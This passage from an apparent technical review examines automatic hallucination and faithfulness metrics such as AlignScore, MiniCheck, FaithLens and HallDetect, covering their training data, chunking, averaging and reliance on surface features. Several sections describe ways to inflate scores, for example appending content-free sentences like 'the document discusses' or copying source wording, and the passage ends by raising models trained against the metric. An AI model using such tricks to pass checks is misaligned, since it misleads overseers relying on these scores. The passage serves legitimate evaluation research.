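- They simply joined each question to its answer. The statements that the language model had written from them were often poor and made results worse.
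- They compared each invented answer with the right one, using rules and a sentence-embedding model, and removed the answer if the two were too similar.
- They took 20,000 examples from each remaining dataset, which gave 452,000 in total, or about a tenth of the original number.

The similarity filter may remove some useful training examples. Embeddings of different numbers can be very similar, so a filter that removes the correct answer "1903" from the invented wrong answers may also remove "1905", which is the kind of wrong answer a detector should learn to reject.

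The retraining also converted every label to "aligned", "no evidence" or "contradiction". In one set of sentence pairs graded for similarity, pairs scoring at least 0.45 became "aligned", those from 0.3 up to 0.45 became "no evidence", and those below 0.3 became "contradiction". Two sentences on unrelated topics are therefore labelled as contradicting each other, although both could be true. Most negative two-way labels also became "contradiction", including those in DocNLI, which does not separate contradicted claims from claims the source doesn't address. So the retrained model's "contradiction" probability is not a reliable sign that the source contradicts a claim.

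Finally, Wang and colleagues added about 40,000 examples with altered names and numbers, bringing the total to roughly 490,000. To make unsupported claims, they took claims that a source supported and had the language model Mistral-7B change a letter or two in the name of a person or organisation, or change a number, date or quantity. Mistral-7B also rewrote some numbers without changing their meaning, such as "100" to "one hundred", so those claims stayed supported.

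They trained DeBERTa, a model about the size of RoBERTa, on this data and called the result LIM-RA, for "Less Is More – Robust AlignScore". The table gives average AUROC on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Contents | AlignScore | LIM-RA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | five sets of summaries, mostly of news | 0.829 | 0.876 |
| TRUE | 11 sets of summaries, dialogue, fact verification and paraphrase | 0.862 | 0.870 |
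| SummEdits | summaries from ten fields, with errors inserted by GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.806 | 0.846 |
| LLMR | seven sets based on language-model responses | 0.685 | 0.732 |

The comparison slightly disadvantages AlignScore, because Wang and colleagues ran it without its usual clean-up of the input text, such as capitalising the first letter. The TRUE averages also overstate how well both models perform, since three of the 11 sets come from datasets that AlignScore was trained on. Without those three, AlignScore averages 0.820 and LIM-RA 0.833.

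### Where the improvement came from

Wang and colleagues also tested partial versions of LIM-RA. The figures below are averages over SummaC, TRUE and SummEdits.

| Model | Training | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | existing entailment model, no AlignScore data | 0.716 |
| DeBERTa | existing entailment model, no AlignScore data | 0.821 |
| AlignScore (RoBERTa) | 4.7 million original examples | 0.832 |
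| RoBERTa | 452,000 cleaned examples | 0.841 |
| DeBERTa | 452,000 cleaned examples | 0.836 |
| LIM-A (DeBERTa) | entailment training, then 452,000 cleaned examples | 0.860 |
| LIM-RA (DeBERTa) | the same, plus name and number edits | 0.864 |

Cleaning the training data and using a tenth of it raised RoBERTa's average score by 0.009. Switching to a DeBERTa model already trained on entailment added another 0.019, and the name and number edits added 0.004. The change of model therefore accounts for more than half of LIM-RA's advantage over AlignScore. That DeBERTa model scored nearly as well as AlignScore even before training on any of AlignScore's data.

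How far the title's "less is more" holds also depends on the model. In a separate test of training size, DeBERTa did best with 452,000 examples, while RoBERTa, which AlignScore uses, did best with 1.6 million. Both did worse with more data than that, which shows that millions of AlignScore's examples added nothing.

### Results on language-model responses

AlignScore and LIM-RA both do worst on LLMR, the benchmark that most resembles the texts developers now need to check. One of its seven sets pairs hypotheses with scientific papers of up to 16,000 tokens. On that set, AlignScore reaches 0.594 and LIM-RA 0.607, not far above guessing. With papers of up to 4,000 tokens, AlignScore reaches 0.624 and LIM-RA 0.714.

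The benchmark is limited because Wang and colleagues assembled it from existing datasets whose errors came from automatic methods, such as prompting ChatGPT for hallucinated text or swapping in a wrong answer. Four of the seven sets have only 200 examples each, so scores on them are imprecise. A language model also wrote the errors in SummEdits, where both models do much better, so document length and the kind of error probably explain more of the drop than whether a language model wrote the text.

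### Two repaired faults

Wang and colleagues added the name and number edits because of failures like these:

| Claim | Source has | AlignScore | LIM-RA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Archduchess Marie Louise was 18 years old when she married Napoleon." | Marie Louise | 0.991 | 0.954 |
| The same, with "Mari Louze" | Marie Louise | 0.965 | 0.438 |
| "The typical elevations of the Blue Ridge Mountains are 2,000 ft." | 2,000 ft | 0.981 | 0.943 |
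| The same, with "2000 ft" | 2,000 ft | 0.021 | 0.862 |

With a threshold of 0.5, AlignScore misses the wrong name and incorrectly flags a missing comma as an error. LIM-RA gets both right, though its score for the wrong name is close to the threshold.

On a larger set of altered names, AlignScore's AUROC was 0.643. Cleaning the data barely changed it (0.640), but training on altered names raised it to 0.848. For numbers, AUROC rose from 0.864 to 0.880 with cleaning and to 0.918 with the added examples. The same procedure produced both the training and the test examples, so these gains may not carry over to other mistakes with names and numbers. The altered names are mostly misspellings, such as "Robert Uruhart" for "Robert Urquhart". Many readers would treat these as typos, while a language model that names the wrong person is more likely to give a correctly spelled name.

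The repair also leaves other faults untested. Someone had to notice that AlignScore failed on names before writing examples to correct it. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) and *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) found that rewording can also shift AlignScore's scores even when the meaning stays the same. LIM-RA's extra examples don't cover reworded sentences, though they do cover rewritten numbers.

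### Earlier and later designs

SummaC, which came before AlignScore, needed very little training. It runs an existing entailment model on every pair of a source sentence and a summary sentence. In one version, a small layer with 50 adjustable numbers turns the results for each summary sentence into a score. Laban and colleagues trained this layer on 10,000 artificial examples, in which rules had altered some of the summaries, for instance by adding a negation. Almost all of SummaC's ability to judge support therefore comes from the entailment model, and that model's training data made a large difference. Balanced accuracy was 62.4% with a model trained on entailment examples based on image captions, and 74.4% with a model of the same type trained on a broader mix of examples.

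*MiniCheck*, published after AlignScore, uses a small number of examples written specifically for training. In one method, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support a fact only when combined. For the claim "Curie won the physics prize before she was 40", these could be "Curie was born in 1867" and "Curie won the physics prize in 1903". GPT-4 then writes one document that includes both sentences and another that leaves one out, so the first supports the claim and the second does not. A second method starts from real documents, removes one sentence at a time and has GPT-4 check which facts the remaining text still supports.

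The two methods produced 14,000 examples. Training AlignScore's RoBERTa model further on these raised its balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact from 70.4% to 72.7%. A larger model, trained on them and 21,000 difficult entailment examples, reached 74.7%. Some of the new examples also had wrong labels. Three of the researchers checked 80 of them and agreed on the right labels. The automatic labels were correct for only 80% of the examples from the first method and 78% from the second.

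The examples were also simpler than real claims. In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to count how many facts a reader would need to connect to verify a claim. One fact was enough for 71% of the claims from MiniCheck's second method, but for only 43% to 51% of the supported claims that language models wrote for real tasks. Lei and colleagues therefore generated claims that connect three or four facts, and made unsupported versions by removing one of the connections from the document. No language model has to judge the label, because it follows from how the example is made.

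In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) filtered the same data that FactCG used. They had a large language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write an explanation and a verdict for each example, and discarded examples whose verdict disagreed with the label. They also removed unhelpful explanations and examples that added little variety. They trained their model on what was left, then trained it further with rewards for correct verdicts and for explanations that helped a weaker model reach the right verdict.

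The table compares these models on 12 datasets, 11 of them from a corrected version of LLM-AggreFact. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. ClearCheck is another recent model trained to reason before giving a verdict.

| Model | Parameters | Training examples | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 355 million | 4.7 million | 75.6 |
| FactCG | 435 million | 52,000 | 78.2 |
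| ClearCheck | 8 billion | 82,000 | 80.1 |
| MiniCheck (larger version) | 7 billion | 35,000 | 80.7 |
| FaithLens | 8 billion | 28,000 | 86.4 |

FaithLens narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which scored 86.1. Part of FaithLens's lead over AlignScore must come from its size, but the data matter too. Removing all filtering lowered its score to 81.2, and removing only the label filter lowered it to 83.5. AlignScore's results varied most across datasets. It scored 92.2 on a set of reasoning steps but 45.7 on a set of news summaries, where *MiniCheck* had already found its balanced accuracy to be 52.4%, barely above guessing.

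Very small models can now match larger ones too. *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a model with one billion parameters, trained to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It reached a balanced accuracy of 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact, compared with 77.4% for the larger MiniCheck. However, it had an advantage because its training examples came from the benchmark's own development set, which draws on the same datasets as the test set. A version trained without the reasoning reached only 57.5%. That version scored 21.7% on a separate set of scientific claims, far below chance, so something besides the missing reasoning may have gone wrong.

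*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports the highest average so far, 79.5%. That was above every average on the benchmark's public leaderboard in mid-November 2026. The system puts questions to models from several providers and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree.

A model can have a good average on LLM-AggreFact and still be weak at checking simple arithmetic. Rao and colleagues turned school arithmetic problems into pairs of claims, one with the right result and one with a plausible wrong one. The larger MiniCheck classified 51.3% of the claims correctly and ThinknCheck 52.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. After training on about 400 claims of this kind and some scientific ones, ThinknCheck reached 61.0%.

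## What is lost when a text is split and its scores averaged

AlignScore's model can read only a few hundred words at once, while developers often need to check a text against a long report or court judgment. AlignScore therefore scores each sentence of the text against source chunks of about 350 tokens, keeps each sentence's best score and averages these. Call the chunks c₁ to cₖ and the sentences s₁ to sₙ, and let a(cᵢ, sⱼ) be the probability that chunk cᵢ supports sentence sⱼ. The score for the whole text is:

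AlignScore = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ a(cᵢ, sⱼ)

The formula has the same shape as BERTScore's precision, with sentences and chunks in place of tokens.

Splitting helps a model detect errors it would otherwise miss. In 2021, Laban and colleagues used the same rule with single source sentences instead of chunks. In their example, an entailment model given a whole document and a three-sentence summary put the probability of entailment at 0.91, although the document did not support the third sentence. When the model scored each summary sentence separately, the best scores were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The low score clearly identified the third sentence, but the average was still 0.67, above the usual threshold of 0.5.

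Zhong and Litman (2025), in *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, found a similar benefit on long documents with human labels. When a MiniCheck model scored each summary as a single claim, its average AUROC over five datasets was 0.558. Scoring the sentences separately and averaging the results raised this to 0.680.

### A false sentence in a good average

Suppose a summary has nine supported sentences that score 0.97 each and one false sentence that scores 0.05. The model scores every sentence correctly, but the average is (9 × 0.97 + 0.05) / 10, or 0.878. Adding ten more supported sentences that score 0.99 each would raise the average to 0.934.

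With a threshold of 0.5, the ten-sentence summary would pass even if five of its sentences were false, because its average score would be 0.51. A threshold of 0.9 would flag the summary with one false sentence in ten, but not the summary with one in twenty. It would also flag a fully supported summary whose sentences all scored 0.88.

Some metrics take the lowest sentence score instead of the average. This gives both summaries 0.05 and exposes the false sentence, but it also lets one mistaken low score set the score for the whole text. With this rule, AlignScore would flag any text containing the correct sentence about the Blue Ridge Mountains, which it scored at 0.021 because of a missing comma. If a model independently gives mistaken low scores to 5% of supported sentences, the rule flags 40% of fully supported ten-sentence texts (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 64% of twenty-sentence ones.

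Oukelmoun and colleagues built HallDetect, a detector whose rule is close to taking the minimum of the claim scores. It breaks a response into short claims. For each claim, it takes the highest entailment probability from any chunk and subtracts the highest contradiction probability from any chunk. If the result is zero or less for any claim, HallDetect flags the whole response.

HallDetect flagged 96% to 100% of the news summaries that contained a hallucination, depending on which language model extracted the claims, but only 58% to 64% of the summaries it flagged contained one. The same entailment model, applied to the whole article and summary at once, flagged 52% of the summaries with a hallucination, and 83% of its flags were correct. On summaries of dialogue, only 21% to 22% of HallDetect's flags were correct. The whole-text check found far fewer hallucinations there, and its flags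 were correct no more often (21%), so the strict rule is probably not the main reason for the many false alarms on dialogue. These comparisons also don't isolate the rule's effect, because HallDetect used shorter claims and five different chunk sizes as well.

When every claim's score is above zero, HallDetect takes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n scores. This gives low scores more weight than an ordinary average does. But in the example above, the geometric mean is 0.72 for the ten-sentence summary and 0.84 for the longer one, so both would still pass a threshold of 0.5.

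Zhong and Litman still averaged the sentence scores, but first lowered those of sentences that seemed more likely to contain errors, based on their grammatical complexity and their place in the text's structure. They raised these scores to a power above 1, so that 0.8 might become 0.64. AlignScore's AUROC rose from 0.775 to 0.812 on summaries of scientific papers but fell from 0.565 to 0.540 on summaries of meetings, and its average over five datasets stayed at about 0.66. Reweighting also does little when a false sentence has a high initial score, which Zhong and Litman often saw in summaries of several news articles.

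### More chunks and more chances to match

Taking the best score over all chunks can let a false claim through. Suppose the source does not support a claim, but each chunk has a 2% chance of seeming to support it. With 40 independent chunks, or about 14,000 tokens, the chance that at least one seems to do so is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55%.

Chunks of a real document are not independent, because they share names and topics. A claim that misleads the model in one chunk is more likely to mislead it in another, so the true figure would be lower than 55%. But adding a chunk can never lower the maximum score, so a longer source can only make a false claim more likely to pass.

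Taking the maximum score across chunks can also lead AlignScore to reject a true claim. The claim "Curie won the physics prize before she was 40" depends on both her birth year and the date of the prize. If a biography gives these in different chunks, neither chunk supports the claim alone. AlignScore keeps the higher of the two low scores and never combines the evidence from both chunks.

*Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) shows how large this problem can be when an entailment model checks passages one at a time. On SQuAD, where a single paragraph contains the answer to each question, the model distinguished that paragraph from others in the same article with an AUROC of 0.951. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, the AUROC was 0.669. Even when the threshold was lowered to 0.10, the model rejected 84% of the passages that contained the answer.

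### The same model with and without chunks

Godbole and Jia measured the effect of chunking on Bespoke-7B, the seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, which can read long documents whole. They ran it once on full documents and once on chunks of 500 tokens, keeping the best result over the chunks. The table shows five of the 12 datasets, counting only documents of more than 500 words. Each cell gives the figure for whole documents first, then the figure for chunks.

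| Dataset | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE (claims from Wikipedia) | 84.4% → 63.3% | 86.5% → 90.6% | 85.5% → 76.9% |
| RAGTruth-Yelp (texts about businesses) | 80.9% → 71.5% | 82.7% → 85.9% | 81.8% → 78.7% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum (summaries of interviews) | 91.6% → 83.8% | 52.5% → 60.2% | 72.1% → 72.0% |
| AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) | 92.3% → 83.0% | 24.4% → 37.8% | 58.4% → 60.4% |
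| ClaimVerify (search engine answers) | 90.3% → 89.9% | 58.8% → 59.3% | 74.6% → 74.6% |

Chunking lowered the share of claims that the model accepted by about six percentage points on average across the 12 datasets. It therefore caused more false alarms and fewer missed errors. Balanced accuracy fell on nine datasets, rose on two and stayed the same on one. It fell most on WiCE, where the model accepted a quarter fewer supported claims.

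To test whether split evidence was responsible, Godbole and Jia counted how many of a claim's two-word sequences appeared in the whole document and how many appeared in the best single chunk. A higher count for the whole document meant that the claim's wording drew on more than one chunk. On eight of 11 datasets, chunking changed the verdict on more than 10% of such claims from "supported" to "unsupported". The opposite change affected fewer than 5% of them on every dataset.

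These results conflict with the 55% calculation. If chunking mainly gave false claims more chances to match, the chunked version would have flagged fewer unsupported claims, but it did not on any dataset. Many of the documents probably filled only a few chunks, though, so the experiment is weak evidence about sources with 40 chunks. It also tested Bespoke-7B rather than AlignScore, which cannot read a long document whole and so cannot be compared in the same way.

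The position of the cuts also matters. Fixed-length chunks can separate a sentence from the section that explains it, so Zhong and Litman used a program to analyse each document's structure, then cut it at the major breaks. AlignScore's average AUROC over their five main datasets rose from 0.658 to 0.675. On a separate set of legal opinions, AlignScore's AUROC fell from 0.735 to 0.594, while the same change raised a MiniCheck model's from 0.611 to 0.690. The legal set has only 50 summaries, so the figures for it are imprecise, but these results are no evidence that one way of cutting suits every metric and document.

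### One score for a whole sentence

AlignScore gives a sentence one score, however many facts the sentence contains. Consider this sentence, checked against the Curie passage:

> Marie Curie, who grew up in Warsaw, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1905 and later won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

The passage supports everything in the sentence except "1905". A perfect entailment model would give the sentence a low score because of that one detail, but a real model might give it a high score because most of it matches. Even a low score would not show which detail is wrong.

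The final score also depends on how the writer divides the facts into sentences. If the model gives a score of 0.05 to the sentence above, a text with only that sentence also scores 0.05. If the writer spreads the same facts over three sentences, the two supported ones might score 0.97 each and the false one 0.05. The average is then 0.66, and the text passes with the same error in it.

Zhong and Litman found that errors are somewhat more common in complex sentences. In summaries of scientific papers and government reports, 79% of sentences with a wrong name or other entity had several clauses or phrases, compared with 69% of sentences without errors.

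Entailment metrics can also miss errors in very simple sentences. Kang, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2024), in *Comparing Hallucination Detection Methods for Multilingual Generation*, tested them on biographies by BLOOMZ-mt, an older multilingual model. They scored each sentence against every sentence of the person's Wikipedia article, kept the best score, and then checked samples in English and Chinese by hand. Of the four facts in one sentence about the footballer Alessandro Del Piero, two were supported, the birth date was wrong, and the article did not mention the birthplace.

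The entailment score's correlation with the share of supported facts was 0.49 for whole sentences but only 0.35 for sentences with a single fact. Part of this drop could be a side effect of the measure, since a single fact is either supported or not, while a longer sentence can be partly supported. But Kang and colleagues also report a ranking measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, and it fell too. On this measure, the entailment metric's score for detecting faulty sentences was about 71% of the way from chance to perfect for whole sentences and 36% for single-fact ones.

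Kang and colleagues show that entailment metrics can miss a wrong fact that stands alone. They did not split long sentences but selected sentences that already contained only one fact. These may have differed in other ways, so the results do not establish that long sentences are easier to check or whether splitting them would help. Dividing text into single facts, as HallDetect does, can also cause errors. Oukelmoun and colleagues report that pronouns separated from the names they refer to lead to false contradictions.

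### Edits that should not change the score

Mujahid and colleagues tested whether metrics give stable scores when the wording of a summary changes but its meaning does not. They used six metrics: AlignScore, two versions of SummaC, Bespoke-7B, BARTScore and UniEval. BARTScore is based on the probability that a language model would generate the summary from the source, and UniEval is based on a trained model's answers to questions about the summary.

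The three datasets contain summaries of science fiction stories averaging about 6,100 tokens, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights averaging 10,800, and sets of computer science papers averaging 14,700. For most metrics, Mujahid and colleagues used embeddings to find the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence, and added one neighbouring sentence on each side to form snippets. They scored the summary sentence against each snippet, kept the highest score, and averaged these scores over the summary. AlignScore also takes the maximum and then the mean, but its usual chunks are longer than these snippets. Bespoke-7B received the full document.

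GPT-4o then edited each summary in seven ways. The table gives average scores for three of the metrics on the legal summaries.

| Version of the summary | AlignScore | Bespoke-7B | UniEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Simpler sentences | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Less varied vocabulary | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Synonyms | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Shortened | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
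| Paraphrased | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Negations meant to keep the meaning | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Unrelated source sentence added | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

On legal text, paraphrasing the summaries lowered AlignScore's average from 0.52 to 0.38, and shortening them lowered it to 0.42. Neither edit had much effect on Bespoke-7B or UniEval. AlignScore was also the least stable of the six metrics on legal text by the absolute size of the changes Mujahid and colleagues measured. Its scores changed less on the other two datasets, but they had little room to fall because the original summaries averaged only 0.18 for the stories and 0.21 for the scientific papers.

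The results for negation are harder to interpret because some of the edits did change the meaning. An entailment model labeled 54% to 68% of the sentences in the negated summaries as contradicting the original summary, compared with at most about 5% for any other edit. Mujahid and colleagues argue that this check can mislead because a summary may keep its overall meaning even if single sentences look contradictory. But in the example they print, the original says certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid dynamics, and the edited version says they do not. The large drops for Bespoke-7B and UniEval may therefore be partly correct. On the stories and scientific papers, AlignScore's average barely changed after negation, which may mean it missed real errors.

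Apart from such accidents, the edits introduce no errors, and the researchers had no human labels for the original summaries. The experiment can therefore measure how stable a metric's scores are, but not how many hallucinations it misses or how many false alarms it raises. A metric that gave every text 0.7 would be perfectly stable but would detect no errors. BARTScore was nearly this constant on the stories, where its average stayed between 0.02 and 0.07 for every version. If a paraphrase keeps the meaning, a drop from 0.52 to 0.38 shows that the score depends on something other than whether the source supports the text, but it doesn't show which score is more accurate.

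### Wider context and general claims

Mujahid and colleagues also varied the amount of text around each retrieved source sentence. AlignScore averaged 0.36 on the original legal summaries with no neighbouring sentences, 0.52 with one on each side, and 0.64 with two. This setting alone moved the average for the same summaries from below 0.5 to above it. The trained version of SummaC rose only from 0.33 to 0.34. Bespoke-7B averaged 0.53 with three-sentence snippets and 0.84 with the full document.

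Mujahid and colleagues treat the higher scores as an improvement. Longer snippets probably do include relevant evidence that short ones cut off, but they also give a false claim more text to match. Without labels, the rise in scores could reflect either effect.

Their last test concerned general claims that condense information from many parts of a document. They measured this with the average cosine similarity between the embedding of a summary sentence s and those of all m source sentences d₁ to dₘ:

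similarity(s, D) = (1/m) Σᵢ cos(s, dᵢ)

On the legal texts and, less strongly, on the stories, scores fell as this similarity rose, with sharp drops for AlignScore and BARTScore. Mujahid and colleagues conclude that the metrics become less reliable on information-dense claims. Split evidence could explain the drops, since no single snippet is likely to support a claim that sums up a whole judgment. But a lower score is a mistake only if the source supports the claim, and nobody had checked whether it did. On the computer science papers, many metrics scored general claims higher, perhaps because several papers repeated the same point and one snippet was enough to support it.

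Zhong and Litman's labelled data also suggest that document length alone does not determine how well AlignScore works. Its AUROC was 0.870 on summaries of government reports averaging about 2,000 words, and 0.775 on summaries of scientific papers more than twice as long. On summaries of combined news articles averaging about 670 words, it was 0.467, slightly worse than guessing.

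## How surface features sway the scores

Besides document length, the amount of wording that the generated text copies from the document also affects the scores. Copied text is usually faithful because a model is unlikely to introduce an error when it repeats a sentence. A trained metric can therefore agree fairly well with human labels by rewarding copied wording, even if it hardly checks what the claim states. This shortcut fails when a model copies most of a sentence but changes one fact.

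### A shortcut that agrees with people

Suppose a metric accepts every claim that mostly copies the source's wording and flags every other claim. The counts below are invented.

| | Copied wording (accepted) | New wording (flagged) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Unsupported claims | 30 | 70 | 100 |

This metric accepts 80% of the supported claims and flags 70% of the unsupported ones, so its balanced accuracy is 75%, about the same as GPT-4's average on LLM-AggreFact in 2024. Yet it misses all 30 unsupported claims that copy the source's wording and wrongly flags all 180 supported claims that use new wording.

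A false sentence can share more wording with its source than a true one does. The Curie passage contains seven of the eight two-word sequences in the false sentence "She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1905", but none of the seven in the true sentence "The physics Nobel of 1903 went to Curie".

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, call a feature like copied wording a spurious correlate. Such a feature correlates with human judgements on the texts researchers happen to use for testing, but not on a test set built to separate the two. For example, a grammar checker would do very well on a test of dialogue quality that contained only professional writing and ungrammatical nonsense.

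One study tested whether the scores of two older trained metrics, FactCC and DAE, depend on copying, using news summaries by 16 systems. It measured copying by "density", the average length of the passages that a summary takes word for word from the article. DAE's scores had a correlation of 0.38 with human judgements of faithfulness and 0.76 with density. For FactCC the figures were 0.36 and 0.59. Density alone correlated with the human judgements about as well as DAE did, and significantly better than FactCC.

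The shortcut also worked for ranking whole systems, but not when the systems copied similar amounts. The table shows how often each measure ranked a pair of systems in the same order as people did. The last column covers only systems that copied little and that people rated above 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness.

| Measure | All pairs | Faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81% | 40% |
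| DAE | 80% | 38% |
| FactCC | 79% | 38% |
| FactCC, built on the Electra language model | 78% | 28% |
| Electra, trained to ignore density | 85% | 59% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the first four measures were wrong more often than right in the second group. The figures for that group are imprecise because it is a subset of 16 systems. For the last row, Durmus and colleagues trained a model to judge faithfulness and penalised it if density could be predicted from its internal representation of the text. The improvement from 28% to 59% suggests that reliance on copying caused much of the failure, though 59% is still weak.

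### Small errors in copied sentences

Newer metrics show a similar pattern. Godbole and Jia tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and three MiniCheck models on LLM-AggreFact's validation data. For each claim, they calculated the share of its two-word sequences that appeared in the source, then sorted the claims for each kind of task into five groups by that share.

In summaries and long answers, the metrics caught only about half of the unsupported claims in the groups with the most overlap. In the groups with the least overlap, they rejected more supported claims, so heavy paraphrasing led to false alarms. The pattern is the same as in the invented table, but milder.

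AlignScore's results on two sets of summaries fit this explanation. On AggreFact-CNN, it accepted 98.5% of the faithful summaries but also 93.2% of the unfaithful ones. On AggreFact-XSum, whose one-sentence summaries usually copy much less, it accepted 44.9% of the unfaithful ones. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of copying, because AggreFact-CNN summaries run to about three sentences and averaging across them could also have hidden errors.

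Overlap may not be the cause of the missed errors in the larger test either. An unsupported claim that shares most of its wording with the source probably contains a small error, such as a wrong date, that any reader would find hard to spot. Likewise, checking a heavily paraphrased claim often takes more inference. Godbole and Jia conclude only that word overlap "may be a significant component" of how the metrics behave. To show that a surface feature changes the score, researchers have to change that feature without changing the facts.

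### Easy and hard examples

Ramprasad and Wallace started by asking how much surface features could explain. They gave a small neural network only these facts about a summary and its source:

- how many two-word sequences they share
- what share of the summary's names and other entities appear in the source
- how similar the embeddings of their sentences are
- what share of the summary's words and sentences are new
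- how much shorter the summary is

The network was trained on human labels from one group of datasets and tested on another. It did about as well as SummaC, UniEval and QuestEval (a question-answering metric) on summaries of documents, and better than all three on summaries of dialogue. It did worse than AlignScore, MiniCheck and a prompted GPT-4, which probably use some information that the surface features do not contain.

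In the 2025 revision of their paper, Ramprasad and Wallace used a classifier of this kind to sort examples into easy, medium and hard. Surface features are enough to label the easy examples correctly, while the hard ones require a closer reading. Every metric did substantially worse on the hard examples. The paper plots the AUROC values but doesn't list them.

Even a careful metric should score somewhat lower on the hard group. Copied wording does accompany support, so such a metric will often agree with the classifier. Annotators' mistakes are probably also concentrated in the hard group, because a wrong label often contradicts the surface features. The result therefore shows that averages over a whole benchmark hide a weakness, but not how much of each metric's score comes from surface features.

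In a related test, the network learned to predict the metrics' scores instead of the human labels. Its predictions had a moderate to strong rank correlation with the actual scores, weakest for UniEval and GPT-4. Ramprasad and Wallace note that this shows only that the metrics may rely on surface features.

### Corrections compared with harmless rewrites

Their next experiment changed the summaries directly. It used summaries in which annotators had found an error, and a version of each that a person had corrected with as few changes as possible. A good metric should score the corrected version higher. GPT-4 also rewrote each faulty summary in several ways that should not affect its accuracy, such as paraphrasing it, substituting synonyms, reordering its sentences or adding an irrelevant sentence from the source.

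The corrections raised scores most for AlignScore, MiniCheck and the prompted GPT-4. They raised UniEval's scores less and did not change QuestEval's on average. Ramprasad and Wallace report a small rise for SummaC in one place and none in another. Both SummaC's and UniEval's scores changed more after the harmless rewrites than after the corrections.

Adding an irrelevant sentence from the source to a summary raised most metrics' scores, often by at least as much as correcting the summary's error did. SummaC and QuestEval scores rose the most. For AlignScore, the gain was about the same as from correcting the error, while for MiniCheck and GPT-4 it was smaller. Averaging explains some of the increase, but the summary still contains its original error.

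Negation had the opposite effect, lowering scores even when the meaning stayed nearly the same, especially those of MiniCheck, UniEval and GPT-4. For example, one summary said that "the author mistakenly believed their ACT test was on a certain day". GPT-4 changed this to say that the author did not realise the test was not on the day they thought.

These comparisons assume that GPT-4's rewrites kept the meaning. Ramprasad and Wallace think GPT-4 rarely introduced new errors, but some of the negations in the similar experiment on long documents clearly introduced some. The results for added source sentences depend less on this assumption, since a sentence taken from the source is very likely to be supported.

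### Sentences with no factual content

If surface features can raise a score, it should be possible to raise it on purpose. Ramprasad and Wallace looked for two-word sequences that were unusually common in the top-scoring fifth of summaries for each metric, and from these they made the fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary is accurate, worded slightly differently for each metric. The AlignScore version is "The summary entails the information the document discusses."

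Neither text contains any fact from the source. Yet replacing the whole summary with one of them raised scores from SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by more than 0.2 on average. Adding them to the end of the summary raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a real error.

The researchers also used 115 pairs of documents and summaries to measure how much higher the metrics scored summaries from larger models, such as GPT-4, than summaries from smaller ones. Adding one of the fixed texts to a summary raised its score by about as much as this gap, and replacing the summary with the text raised the score by three to eight times the gap.

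The table shows one example for each of the four metrics. Ramprasad and Wallace picked these by hand, so they are not typical. The "simple average" column is calculated here from the two columns before it.

| Metric | Original summary | Added text alone | Simple average | Summary with added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| SummaC | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
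| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

A threshold of 0.5 would flag all four original summaries, but after the addition it would flag only MiniCheck's. For UniEval and MiniCheck, averaging explains the whole rise, because each metric gives the empty text a very high score that offsets the low score of the original claim.

The added sentence does not fully explain the higher score in AlignScore's example. The original summary, "The PlayStation 4 was released in the UK on November 29, 2013", scored 0.33. If the added sentence kept its score of 0.93, the PlayStation sentence must have risen to 0.59 for the average to reach 0.76. AlignScore scores each sentence separately, so adding a second sentence should not change the first one's score. The cause may be the full stop, which is missing from the original as printed but present in the longer version.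 A missing comma changed AlignScore's verdict on the height of the Blue Ridge Mountains.

Taking the lowest sentence score instead of the average would not fix the high score for the added sentence itself. The source contains nothing about whether the summary is accurate, so a model that judges support should label the added sentence "neutral".

The trick did not work on every metric. QuestEval's scores hardly changed, and GPT-4's fell. When asked to explain its scores, GPT-4 sometimes pointed out that the added phrase was misleading. But its scores rose when the summary was replaced with a disclaimer about possible errors in interpreting the source.

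### Are the added sentences a fair test?

Ramprasad and Wallace acknowledge that their altered summaries may be unlike anything in the metrics' training data, in which case strange scores would be unsurprising and would reveal little about how the metrics perform on ordinary text. They respond that developers offer these metrics as a way to check any summary against any document, so it is unclear which texts would count as ordinary.

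The reply is a fair criticism of how people present the metrics, but it does not show that language models often write such sentences. The gains of 0.1 to 0.15 therefore do not estimate how many errors a metric misses in normal use. The word-overlap test is better evidence for that, because Godbole and Jia used claims that nobody had altered to fool a metric. "The document discusses" is also less artificial than it may seem, since its words came from summaries that already scored well.

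The objection is weakest when developers train a language model to score highly on the metric, because training favours any text that raises the score, including text the metric's designers never expected.

### Training a model on the score

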